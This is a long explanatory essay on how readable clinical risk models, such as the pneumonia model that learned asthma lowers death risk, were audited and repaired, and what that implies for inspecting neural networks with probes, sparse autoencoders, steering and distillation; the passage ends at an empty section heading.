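# What glass-box clinical model audits imply for inspecting large neural AI systems

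## Readable clinical models, neural networks and what an audit is

A glass-box model is a predictive model whose whole computation a person can read directly. Medical researchers have built them to estimate risks such as the chance that a patient with pneumonia will die, or that a discharged patient will be readmitted within a month. Most AI systems now in wide use are neural networks, which nobody can read this way. Developers design the training process, but training determines what the finished network computes, and the developers mostly do not know what that is.

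In the 1990s, researchers reading a model of pneumonia risk found that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk, and they found this before any such model was used to guide patient care. What did that success depend on, and how much of it can be repeated with a deep network or a language model, whose internal features no person defined?

### Risk models and their scores

A clinical risk model is a function that takes a list of input variables, which people defined and named before training (age, heart rate, a history of asthma), and returns a probability. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), for example, uses pneumonia data first studied two decades earlier. The data contain 46 input variables for each of 14,199 patients and one outcome, death, which occurred in 10.86 percent of cases. To train a model, researchers adjust the function until its probabilities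 fit the outcomes of patients already on record. They then check it on patients they held back, in this case 4,352.

The usual score in that check is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is forbidding but the quantity is simple. Pair every patient who had the outcome with every patient who did not, and count the share of pairs in which the model gave the first patient the higher risk. As a formula, in the form that *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (2021) gives for hospital readmission:

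AUC = (1 / N₊N₋) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(Ŷᵢ > Ŷⱼ)

Here i runs over the N₊ patients with the outcome, j runs over the N₋ patients without it, Ŷ is the predicted probability, and 1(…) equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the pneumonia patients, logistic regression (a standard method that gives each variable one fixed weight) scored 0.843, and the best readable model of Caruana and colleagues scored 0.858. The readable model therefore put about fourteen more of every thousand pairs in the right order.

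AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases by risk. *Perioperative risk scores* (2024) points out that it does not show how many cases a model catches or misses at a particular risk threshold. It also does not measure calibration, such as whether a predicted 10 percent risk comes true one time in ten. Because AUC is calculated from the records as they stand, a model that exploits a pattern in them gets a better AUC even if the pattern would be dangerous as a guide to care.

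### Additive models

The readable models in question are mostly generalized additive models. Their general form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

The outcome is y, and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability. Each xⱼ is an input variable, each fⱼ is a function of that variable alone, called a shape function, and β₀ is the baseline constant. The link function g connects the sum to the probability. In a risk model g is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so each term contributes points to a total score s, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 means a probability of one half, −1 means 27 percent and −2 means 12 percent. A baseline risk of one in ten corresponds to a score of about −2.2. Each additional point multiplies the odds by e, roughly 2.7.

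In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the age graph adds about 0.35 to the risk score of an 86-year-old patient, and a fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more. If the fever adds exactly 1 and all the other terms add nothing, the score rises from −2.2 to −0.85, and the predicted risk of death rises from 10 percent to 30 percent.

Nothing else happens between the patient's data and the prediction, so such a model can be drawn without loss. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software package for building these models, compares each fⱼ to a lookup table in which one finds the patient's value, reads off the contribution and adds it to the rest. The graph of fⱼ is therefore part of the model itself, and anyone with all the graphs and the baseline could reproduce every prediction by hand. *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) defines a model as glass-box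 if it can be "completely described by a collection of simple plots".

Some effects depend on two variables at once, and an extended form of the model makes room for them:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), with i ≠ j

Each fᵢⱼ takes two values and returns one number, so it can be drawn as a heat map, with one variable on each axis and colour showing that number. For example, risk rises with age among pneumonia patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Separate graphs for age and cancer could not show this. The 46 variables allow 1,035 pairs. The fitting procedure fits the single-variable terms first, ranks the pairs by how well they explain what those terms miss, and keeps the top few. In the pneumonia model it kept ten pairs, for 56 terms in all.

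Raising one graph by a point everywhere and lowering another by a point everywhere leaves every prediction unchanged, so different sets of graphs can represent the same model. Builders remove this ambiguity by setting each graph's average over the training patients to zero. This also lets an editor delete a term without biasing the remaining predictions.

The graphs describe the model exactly, but not the patients. Caruana and colleagues warn that their models still rest on correlation, and that adding or dropping a variable and retraining would change the graphs of other variables.

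### Inside a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by learned weights, sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting list, called the layer's activations, goes to the next layer. Each position in the list is a neuron. Neurons would be easier to inspect if each stood for one thing, because we could then plot it and name it, much as with the age graph.

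A single neuron often has several apparently unrelated meanings, which is called polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two examples from ResNet50, a network that classifies images. One neuron responds strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and another responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

The main proposed explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out the standard model of it. The activation vector h is a sum of directions w₁, w₂ and so on, each scaled by the current value of its feature:

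h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d·w_d

If h has m entries and there are more than m features, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and some must overlap. Suppose only the first two features are active and their directions have length 1. Reading along the first direction then yields f₁ + f₂(w₁·w₂). With an angle of 60 degrees between the two, half of the second feature leaks into the reading of the first. A network can live with such interference as long as the features are rarely active together. In the extreme case of two features in a single dimension, the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, whereas a suitable nonlinear one recovers nearly all of it if the features are rare enough. (Superposition need not be the whole story. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons also appear when perfectly perpendicular features lie at an angle to the neuron axes.)

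An internal feature is a pattern in the activations that the network learned and that people have to find and name afterwards. With an input variable such as respiration rate, somebody decided what it means and how to record it before training began. People may also be unable to name an internal feature. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow for concepts that contribute to a network's computation but match no category people have a word for.

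### Ways of looking inside

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, give each input a share of the credit for a prediction. Van Ness and colleagues distinguish an opaque model with an explanation attached from a glass-box model on the grounds that the explanation is approximate. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the parameters of the model they are meant to explain. Even a good explanation of this type identifies which inputs mattered but not how the network used them.

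A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. For example, researchers might label a few thousand texts as French or not French, record the network's activations on each, and fit a logistic regression to predict the label. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe two limits of probes in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A probe can only find a concept that somebody already thought to label, and it detects a correlation, so the network may not use the information the probe finds. The experiments in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) support the second point. Disturbing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the language model's behaviour, though a smaller set of features did affect both.

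A sparse autoencoder gets around the need for labels. It is a second network, and its job is to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list z in which only a few numbers are not zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation from them:

ĥ = b + Dz

The columns of D are the dictionary, b is a constant, and each entry is a latent, a candidate for an internal feature. Something is always left over, the reconstruction error h − ĥ. Because the dictionary comes from unlabelled data, it can turn up things nobody was looking for. But the label that a researcher then attaches to a latent is a hypothesis, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, insist after going through 138 studies, and it has to predict when the latent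 will fire on new text. (A more recent relative, the natural language autoencoder, uses a pair of language models to turn an activation into text and to rebuild the activation from that text.)

It is still unclear how far the dictionary itself can be trusted. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that accounted for 99.96 percent of the variance in its activations. Yet 99.9 percent of that variance lay along a single direction that is easy to copy, and the dictionaries missed 33 percent of the variance outside it. The latents also varied between training runs. For the older model GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second dictionary that differed only in its random start. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards partly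 solved the problem. Between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top latents then recurred in the affected models, though the share across whole dictionaries was still only 44 to 68 percent. The age graph of an additive model has no analogous problem, since it does not depend on a second model to approximate the first.

Steering means changing a network's activations while it runs in order to change its output. The simplest way is to add some multiple of a direction to h. With a sparse autoencoder one can edit the latents from z to z′ and set

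h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This form keeps the reconstruction error in place, so the effect of the edit isn't confused with damage from the approximation. Steering provides the causal test that a probe lacks, but the results can be misleading. A direction estimated from a limited set of examples may carry traces of other features that occurred alongside the intended one, a problem that *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) attributes to superposition. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe an edit that changed the model's answer through a route that had been inactive until then, so its success was not evidence of how the model normally arrived at its answer.

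### Reading and testing

The word "audit" has several meanings. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders with access to non-public information audit a developer by verifying its safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices, including company procedures. In the narrower sense that fits the pneumonia case, an audit is a search for harmful things a model has learned, done to decide whether and how to use the model. An auditor can do this by testing the model or by reading it.

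Testing means choosing inputs and observing outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls the access this requires black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that test results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, and that the auditor needs no theory of its inner workings. But there are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors rely on their own guesses about which ones matter. A tester of a pneumonia model would have to think of comparing two patients who differ only in asthma, whereas someone reading through the model's graphs would eventually reach the asthma graph even without suspecting a problem. Barez and colleagues add that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and that two models with identical outputs may differ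 inside, with one relying on a brittle shortcut.

Reading a model requires white-box access, meaning access to its weights and activations. For an additive model, that access is almost enough, because anyone with the file can plot the graphs. The developer of a neural network has every weight and can watch every multiplication, but still cannot start reading the model without using a probe, a dictionary or some other tool to form hypotheses about what the numbers mean. Those hypotheses then need to be tested. This is one reason why Barez and colleagues, who favour looking inside, treat it as a complement to behavioural testing and not as a replacement.

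Casper and colleagues distinguish a further kind of access, which they call outside-the-box access, to training data, documentation and the developer's internal findings. This access matters for readable models too. A graph can show that a model assigns some group of patients a low risk, but to find out why, an auditor has to know how those patients entered the data and what care the hospital gave them.

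## The asthma rule in the pneumonia study

### Deciding who could stay at home

Treating pneumonia in an American hospital in the 1990s cost 18 to 28 times as much as treating it at home, and hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. A project at the University of Pittsburgh, joined by machine-learning researchers from Carnegie Mellon, set out to identify the patients who could safely stay at home. Doctors would consult the project's model when they were unsure about a patient. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explained in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that it would ideally need only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017), who had worked on the project's neural networks, summarized how the predicted risk would determine care. Low-risk patients would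 take antibiotics at home and call if they were not feeling better, and high-risk patients would be admitted.

The larger of the researchers' two sets of records, which Caruana and colleagues reused in 2015, covers 14,199 patients admitted to 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used it to compare eight methods in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. For each method, they sorted the test patients by predicted risk and counted the deaths among the safest tenth, the safest fifth and so on up to six tenths. At each group size, the eight death rates were within one percentage point of each other. With every method, fewer than 1.5 percent of patients in the safest 30 percent died.

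The smaller set has 2,287 patients, some treated at home, and a broader outcome: death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure or shock. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) reported an AUC of 0.863 for the best neural network on this set and 0.774 for logistic regression. These seem to be the figures that Caruana and colleagues later quoted as 0.86 and 0.77.

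That comparison makes readable models look worse than they were. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 when trained on half as many patients, and Cooper and colleagues thought the drop might be due to how they selected its variables. A rule learner, which is also readable, scored 0.851, and its difference from the network was not statistically significant with 686 test patients. Choosing the rules over the network therefore lowered AUC by about 0.01, if at all.

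### The rule and the decision

A rule learner searches the training data for rules of the form "if the patient has these findings, predict this class". For example, one rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5 mmHg. Ambrosino and colleagues generated a large collection of rules, then used a second program to select a subset based on how much worse one type of mistake was than the other. If two rules disagreed about a patient, a weighted vote decided the prediction. When the researchers counted a death among "low risk" patients as thirty times worse than a needless "high risk" label, the selected rules classified 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low risk. Fifteen of them (1 percent) died, which was about the rate the project's clinicians wanted, so the method worked on the test data.

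*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the program learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Even a layperson would doubt this. When the researchers asked the doctors about it, they said the pattern was probably real. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, so patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital, possibly even into intensive care. These patients also watch their breathing and tend to seek help sooner. Fast and aggressive treatment had pushed their death rate below everyone else's, so a hospital that relied on a model trained to equate low death rates with low risk might send them home.

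The rule does not appear in the project's 1995 and 1997 papers, so the story rests on Caruana's later accounts, which differ in certainty. In the 2017 version, the doctors say "probably" and "possibly", but in the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues state as fact that asthma patients usually went directly to intensive care. None of the 46 variables in the larger data set records treatment, so nobody could have used it to check the explanation.

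The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the neural networks had surely found it too. Caruana and colleagues list several ways they could have dealt with this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, removing the asthma variable, or relabelling every asthma patient as having died, as a stand-in for the care they had received. They admit that the last option confuses care with dying. The team worried more about what else the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. Nobody knew of such a pattern or had a way to look for all the patterns of that type.

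The network in the 1997 comparison had only 63 inputs, eight hidden units and about 600 weights, which would fit on a few printed pages. Even so, Cooper and colleagues described it as difficult to inspect or to modify with medical knowledge missing from the data. The team dropped the networks and continued only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could change that weight to zero or a positive number.

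Work on readable tools continued. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) used data from 14,199 inpatients to derive a rule that sorts patients into five risk classes. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial of 1,743 patients in which doctors who saw a mortality model's output used fewer hospital resources, with no harm to patients.

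### The same data twenty years later

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained their 56-term additive model on the larger data set, splitting patients into training and test sets as the 1997 study had. It scored 0.858, higher than two opaque methods, random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). Caruana judges it to be as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. One of the model's graphs showed asthma lowering the risk of death.

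Other graphs also looked suspicious, with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowering the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this. (In the 2017 account, Caruana names chest pain and heart disease instead.) The team had missed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. A list of rules contains only the patterns the program selected, whereas the additive model has a graph for every variable.

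Reading the graphs also exposed a problem with the records. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape, which led Caruana and colleagues to find that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The people who compiled the database had entered normal values as zero, the same code they used for missing values, and 91 percent of the patients had a heart rate of zero. If a hospital connected this model to a monitor that reported a healthy pulse of 80, the model would use a part of the graph that wasn't based on any patients. No accuracy score on the old records could have revealed this, because the test patients' records had the same gap.

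### One death rate, two risks

Confounding by treatment means that a group looks low-risk in the data because it received better care, although it does not need less care. The two quantities that get mixed up can be written out. Let x stand for a patient's other findings and t for the type of care. The records of past patients give

P(death | asthma, x) = Σₜ P(death | asthma, x, t) · P(t | asthma, x)

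This is the average death rate of asthma patients over the kinds of care that doctors actually gave them. For an admission decision we need something else:

P(death | asthma, x, do(t = home))

The "do" means that somebody sets the treatment rather than observing which one the patient got. If doctors treat asthma patients like everyone else, the two probabilities may be close. If doctors rush asthma patients into intensive care, the first can be low while the second is high.

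An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. The numbers in brackets are the share of each group that received that type of care.

| | Death rate in intensive care | Death rate in ordinary hospital care | Death rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 7% (90% of patients) | 20% (10% of patients) | 8.3% |
| No asthma | 5.5% (10% of patients) | 11.5% (90% of patients) | 10.9% |

Asthma patients do worse than other patients under either type of care, but they die less often overall because nearly all of them got the better type. A model trained on asthma status but not treatment learns the overall death rates in the last column, and training it on a million patients would only make its estimates of those rates more precise.

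The table has no column for patients at home, and the larger data set also contained only people who had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this in 1997, stating that their models assumed a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They added that the ideal remedy, randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, would be unethical. If the doctors were right, the assumption failed for patients with asthma. So the paper had already described the general danger, and the readable rule identified a specific group of patients it could harm.

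The smaller data set did include patients treated at home, but it didn't remove the difficulty. At one setting, the best network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of those had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues used figures like these to estimate possible savings of about 1.5 billion dollars a year in American emergency departments. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumes, as they make clear, that these patients would have done just as well at home.

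The additive model computes a patient's predicted risk from a log-odds score. For an invented patient with asthma whose other terms add up to zero, the score starts at a baseline of −2.105, equivalent to the 10.86 percent death rate in the data. If the asthma term is −0.3, also an invented value, the score falls to −2.405 and the predicted risk to 8.3 percent. If an editor changes the term to +0.3, the score becomes −1.805 and the risk 14.1 percent.

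This patient would stay in the hospital with either figure. The asthma term does harm when a patient's risk is close to the cut-off. For example, suppose a hospital treats everyone below 1 percent at home, and a younger patient's risk would be 1.2 percent without the asthma term. A term of −0.3 lowers the prediction to 0.9 percent, so the patient goes home, while a term of +0.3 raises it to 1.6 percent, so the patient stays.

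Whether −0.3 is an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting prices and reserves needs to know how many patients will die under the care they will actually get. Editing the model would make it worse for that purpose. The fit is the same for either use, so an auditor has to know the intended use before reading the first graph.

### Was the doctors' explanation right?

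The doctors had claimed that the lower death rate was real and that better care had produced it. Later studies support the first claim more than the second.

Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014), in *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, examined all hospital stays in Switzerland from 2002 to 2010. They matched 2,700 pneumonia patients with asthma to patients of the same age and sex, admitted in the same month, who had no chronic lung disease. Among the asthma patients, 1.4 percent died in hospital, compared with 4.8 percent of the matched patients. The gap was smaller for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, at 5.8 against 6.7 percent, but it was in the same direction as the suspect lung-disease term in the 2015 model.

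Hospitalised patients with asthma also had better outcomes in studies of related infections. Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues (2012), in *Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection*, studied 1,520 patients in 75 British hospitals during the 2009 pandemic. Of the patients with asthma, 11.2 percent needed intensive care or died, compared with 19.8 percent of those without. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 in Spain, puts the odds of death for hospitalised patients with asthma at 0.73 times those for other hospitalised patients.

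*Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, by Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, is an exception. They followed 4,079 pneumonia patients over twelve years and found similar mortality with and without asthma, although the asthma patients were on average nine years younger. Only 139 of the patients had asthma, which is few for comparing deaths.

Why asthma patients do better is much less clear. The British result fits poorly with the explanation that they went straight to intensive care, since fewer of them were admitted to intensive care or died. But that study covered influenza patients in another country and decade, so it can't refute this explanation for American hospitals in the 1980s. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers people with severe sepsis who were all already in intensive care. Within 28 days,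 21.6 percent of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4 percent of those without asthma. Access to intensive care cannot explain that gap, though earlier arrival might.

Dusemund and colleagues indirectly tested the idea that earlier attention protects people with asthma. Patients with heart failure are also under close medical supervision and learn to watch for breathlessness. If that were enough to protect people, they should do well too, but 12.5 percent of them died, against 9.4 percent of their matched controls. I would not put much weight on this test by itself, and neither do Dusemund and colleagues, because doctors may have mistaken the pneumonia for heart trouble and treated it late. Their other possible explanations include inhaled steroids that damp inflammation, different bacteria, and a lower threshold for admitting people with asthma, which would fill the hospital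 group with milder cases. The Swiss database had no information on steroids, intensive care or severity, so they couldn't decide between these explanations. *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* proposes that the overactive immune pathways of asthma help to fight infection.

How to repair the model depends on why patients with asthma had a lower death rate. If the reason is fast treatment, patients sent home would lose the benefit. If the reason is inhaled steroids, they would keep it at home, and a negative asthma term would be partly right. Under any of these explanations, the team had good reason to distrust the term, because a low death rate among people in hospital is no evidence that they would be safe without hospital care. The audit found a real danger in the model, but the explanation of its origin is still a plausible guess.

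### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to delete the asthma term from the finished model. Its predictions stay unbiased on average, and the prediction for the invented patient above returns to 10.9 percent. Asthma still has some influence, because another of the 46 variables counts how many of ten chronic conditions a patient has, and asthma is one of them.

Deleting the term is different from deleting the variable and retraining the model. Caruana warns that removing asthma, chest pain and heart disease from the data does not solve the problem, and recommends keeping such variables and editing what the model learned from them. Without an asthma variable, a retrained model can recover part of the pattern from correlated variables such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. It would then still lower the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but no graph labeled "asthma" would show this.

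An editor can also redraw the term so that asthma raises the score. This uses medical knowledge that the records lack, but someone has to choose the value. In the invented table, 20 percent of asthma patients in ordinary hospital care died, which implies a term of about +0.72, more than twice the +0.3 used in the example. The right value for patients at home could be even higher. The test set can't be used to choose the value because it contains the same confounded patients, so the repaired model would tend to perform worse on it than the faulty one.

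The third repair is to record the treatment, add it as an input and retrain the model. The model could then estimate the same patient's risk in hospital and at home. Cooper and colleagues planned this in 1997 for the smaller data set. But in their 2005 study, the network used the type of care only as an extra quantity to predict during training. This can improve its estimate of how ill a patient is, but it doesn't provide a comparison of the patient's risk in hospital and at home.

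Such a comparison also needs enough asthma patients who were treated at home. Only 280 of the 686 test patients, with or without asthma, were treated at home, and five of those 280 had a dire outcome. Doctors also choose whom to send home. If they send the mildest cases, for reasons that no variable captures, home treatment will look protective, and a new confounding problem will replace the old one. Still, this is the only one of the three repairs that could replace an expert's number with an estimate from patients. Deleting or redrawing the term takes minutes and is a sensible precaution until better data exist.

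### From 56 graphs to 4,456

The second model in the 2015 paper predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients from one large hospital and tested it on 100,823 from the following year, of whom about 9 percent were readmitted. Each patient had 3,956 variables, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. The model has 4,456 terms and scored 0.783, level with the best opaque method and ahead of logistic regression at 0.752.

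Anybody can read each of those terms, as in the pneumonia model, but reading them all at a minute each would take 74 hours. The paper instead shows the predictions for three patients, with the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most. The first patient, with a predicted risk of 93 percent, had been admitted 19 times in the past year. The second, also at 93 percent, had received a series of cancer and immune-suppressing drugs, and that patient's six terms together multiplied the odds of readmission by more than four. The third was an average case at 9 percent.

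The explanations are sensible and probably useful to a doctor treating a patient. As an audit, they cover only 18 terms, or 0.4 percent of the model, and the way those terms are selected makes another asthma rule harder to find. The asthma term lowered risk, so a term like it would come near the bottom of a list that starts with the largest increases in risk. Caruana and colleagues also suggest ranking terms across the whole model, for instance by how much the AUC drops without them, but removing a harmful term that affects few patients may hardly change the AUC.

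They did find one similar pattern. Having between 100 and 200 outpatient visits in a year lowered a patient's predicted risk of readmission. Many of these patients were on dialysis and came to the hospital once or twice a week, so they were already receiving their care there. A reader who knows how dialysis works will not conclude that they are healthy. The paper does not report how many of the other four thousand terms are similar.

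### What the asthma audit relied on

Six conditions made it possible to find the asthma rule, understand the danger and remove it:

1. Named inputs: clinicians had chosen and defined "asthma" as a variable before training, so what the model learned about it was already in words that a doctor could judge.
2. Exact reading: the rule, weight or graph that people read was itself a part of the computation, so its accuracy as a description was never in question.
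3. Full coverage: the model was small enough for someone to look at every term, including those that nobody suspected.
4. Recognisable error: the doctors knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia and how hospitals respond to it, so they could see that the rule was unsafe for deciding admissions.
5. Local repair: an editor could delete or redraw the asthma term and leave all the other terms as they were.
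6. The same object in use: the model that people read and corrected was the one that would go on to score patients.

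## Using a readable model to check an opaque one trained on the same data

### The inference from the rule learner

The pneumonia project team never inspected the neural networks, but inferred from the rule learner that they had also learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned it, while Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, writes "probably". *VINE* (2019), which presents a tool for visualising opaque models, states as fact that the network would have placed asthma patients lower in the triage order.

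The inference needs three premises:

1. The network's training records contained the pattern.
2. The network could represent the pattern, and learning it improved the fit.
3. The network applied the pattern in the same direction to the patients whose care would depend on its score.

The records almost certainly contained the pattern, since logistic regression and the later additive model found it too.

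A neural network would probably learn this pattern too, because a fixed reduction in risk for one yes-or-no variable is easy to represent and training favours whatever improves the fit. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* about the missing heart rates in the same records. Their additive model adds 0.22 to the risk score of a patient with a recorded normal pulse, though patients with normal pulses had the lowest risk. They expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make much the same mistake, because most methods interpolate where they have no data. They name one exception, a Bayesian model with strong prior assumptions, which could keep the prediction near a lower baseline. Measures against overfitting might similarly keep a network from learning a pattern that is weak or affects few patients.

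It is harder to know how the network applied the pattern. Networks combine variables freely, so one could predict lower risk for most asthma patients but higher risk for those with low blood oxygen. It could also base part of the pattern on wheezing or chronic lung disease. Any claim about how the network treated asthma patients is therefore only probable.

Caruana and colleagues could have tested the inference in an afternoon by running each test patient through the network twice, once with asthma and once without, and averaging the difference in predicted risk. They do not report doing this. The test would have answered the question only for asthma, though. The inference itself can't reveal patterns in the network that nobody has already found in another model. If a network is more accurate than the readable model, it must have learned something that the readable model did not.

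### Fitting a readable model to the network itself

A more direct approach is distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, applied it to several networks, including two trained on the 14,199 pneumonia patients. They recorded the log-odds F(x) that a network gave each patient and fitted an additive model to those numbers:

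F̂(x) = h₀ + Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ), choosing the graphs hᵢ to minimise the average of (F(x) − F̂(x))²

The mimic model, F̂, is fitted without the patients' actual outcomes, so it should describe the network and not the patients. Tan and colleagues checked this with artificial data from a formula whose correct graphs they knew. They trained a large network and a small one, with typical errors of 0.14 and 0.48. The small network's mimic model had cruder graphs, which would not have happened if mimic models only redrew the data. In another check, they trained a network on pneumonia data that doctors had sorted into ranges. The mimic model's inputs were the original measurements, but its graphs for blood oxygen and respiration rate had steps at the doctors' boundaries.

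One of the pneumonia networks had a single layer of eight hidden units, like the network from 1997. The other had two layers of 512, and the model trained to mimic it typically missed its log-odds by 0.35. For a patient with the average risk of 10.9 percent, an error of that size would move the prediction to 7.9 or 14.7 percent. The asthma graph could still be right about asthma patients as a group, because individual errors partly cancel in an average. But Tan and colleagues do not discuss asthma, so we still don't know whether even these newer networks learned the pattern.

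Averaging can also hide effects that differ between groups. Suppose a network subtracts 0.6 from the score of asthma patients under 65 and adds 0.6 for older ones, and the two groups are equally large. A mimic model with only single-variable graphs would show a flat line for asthma, even though the network underestimates the risk of the younger patients, who are most likely to be sent home. Similarly, when Tan and colleagues added the product x₁x₂ to the formula for their artificial data, the graph for x₂ did not change, because x₁ averaged zero. Heat maps for pairs of variables can reveal such effects. On bicycle rental data, adding pairs cut one measure of error from 0.98 to 0.60.

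A mimic model is perhaps most useful for deciding what to test. In a network that scored credit applicants, Tan and colleagues looked at 16 variables that were each supposed to push the score in a known direction. The mimic's graph for one of them, the number of months since the applicant last opened an account, showed the opposite direction. They then tested the network itself by varying that number for each applicant and keeping everything else the same. The prediction moved in the wrong direction for 70 percent of applicants, so the fault was in the network and not only in its mimic.

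### Distill-and-compare

An outside auditor often cannot run the opaque model at all. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, assume that the auditor has only a table of past cases, with each person's known variables, the score the model gave and what happened afterwards. The audit then goes as follows:

1. Put the scores on the same scale as the outcomes. The Chicago police's score for involvement in a shooting, for example, hardly tracks real risk below 350 and then rises sharply, so it needs stretching first.
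2. Fit an additive model to the scores. This is the mimic model.
3. Fit a second additive model, of the same type and on the same people, to the real outcomes. This is the outcome model.
4. For each variable, subtract the outcome model's graph from the mimic model's. Where the difference is positive, and too large to be noise, the opaque model assigns more risk than the outcomes justify.
5. Check whether the opaque model used variables that the table lacks. If it did, and they help to predict the outcome, both additive models will tend to go wrong on the same people, so their errors will be correlated.

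The method worked on two scores whose formulas were at least partly known. One was a simple formula for finding weapons in police stops, with weights of 3, 1 and 1 on three variables. Using data on 126,457 stops with 40 variables, the mimic model recovered those weights and gave the other variables zero weight. The other was a Chicago police score. The police said it used eight of the 16 variables in the data, and the mimic model gave no weight to the remaining eight.

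Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records of fewer than 7,000 people that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county. The two models showed similar effects for earlier offences and for ages 20 to 70, but differed for 18- and 19-year-olds. COMPAS seemed to assign this age group low risk, although their actual risk looked highest. It also seemed to overestimate risk for Black defendants and for women, and underestimate it for white defendants, relative to actual outcomes.

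The mimic model copied COMPAS poorly, which weakens these findings. Its typical error was 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the mimic's training data reduced its error only to 1.98. The errors of the mimic and outcome models were correlated at 0.10 to 0.13, compared with close to zero in the other three audits. Tan and colleagues conclude that ProPublica's table probably lacks variables that COMPAS uses. The race graph may partly reflect the effects of those variables, so it does not establish that COMPAS takes race as an input. It does suggest that the scores differ by race in a way that the recorded outcomes do not explain.

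The subtraction would not have caught the asthma rule. Asthma patients died less often in the records, so the outcome model would also have shown asthma lowering risk, and the difference would have been about zero. Step 4 finds places where an opaque model departs from the records, but the asthma rule was dangerous because it followed them. To catch it, an auditor would have had to read the mimic model's asthma graph by itself and know enough medicine to see the problem.

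### Equal accuracy, different graphs

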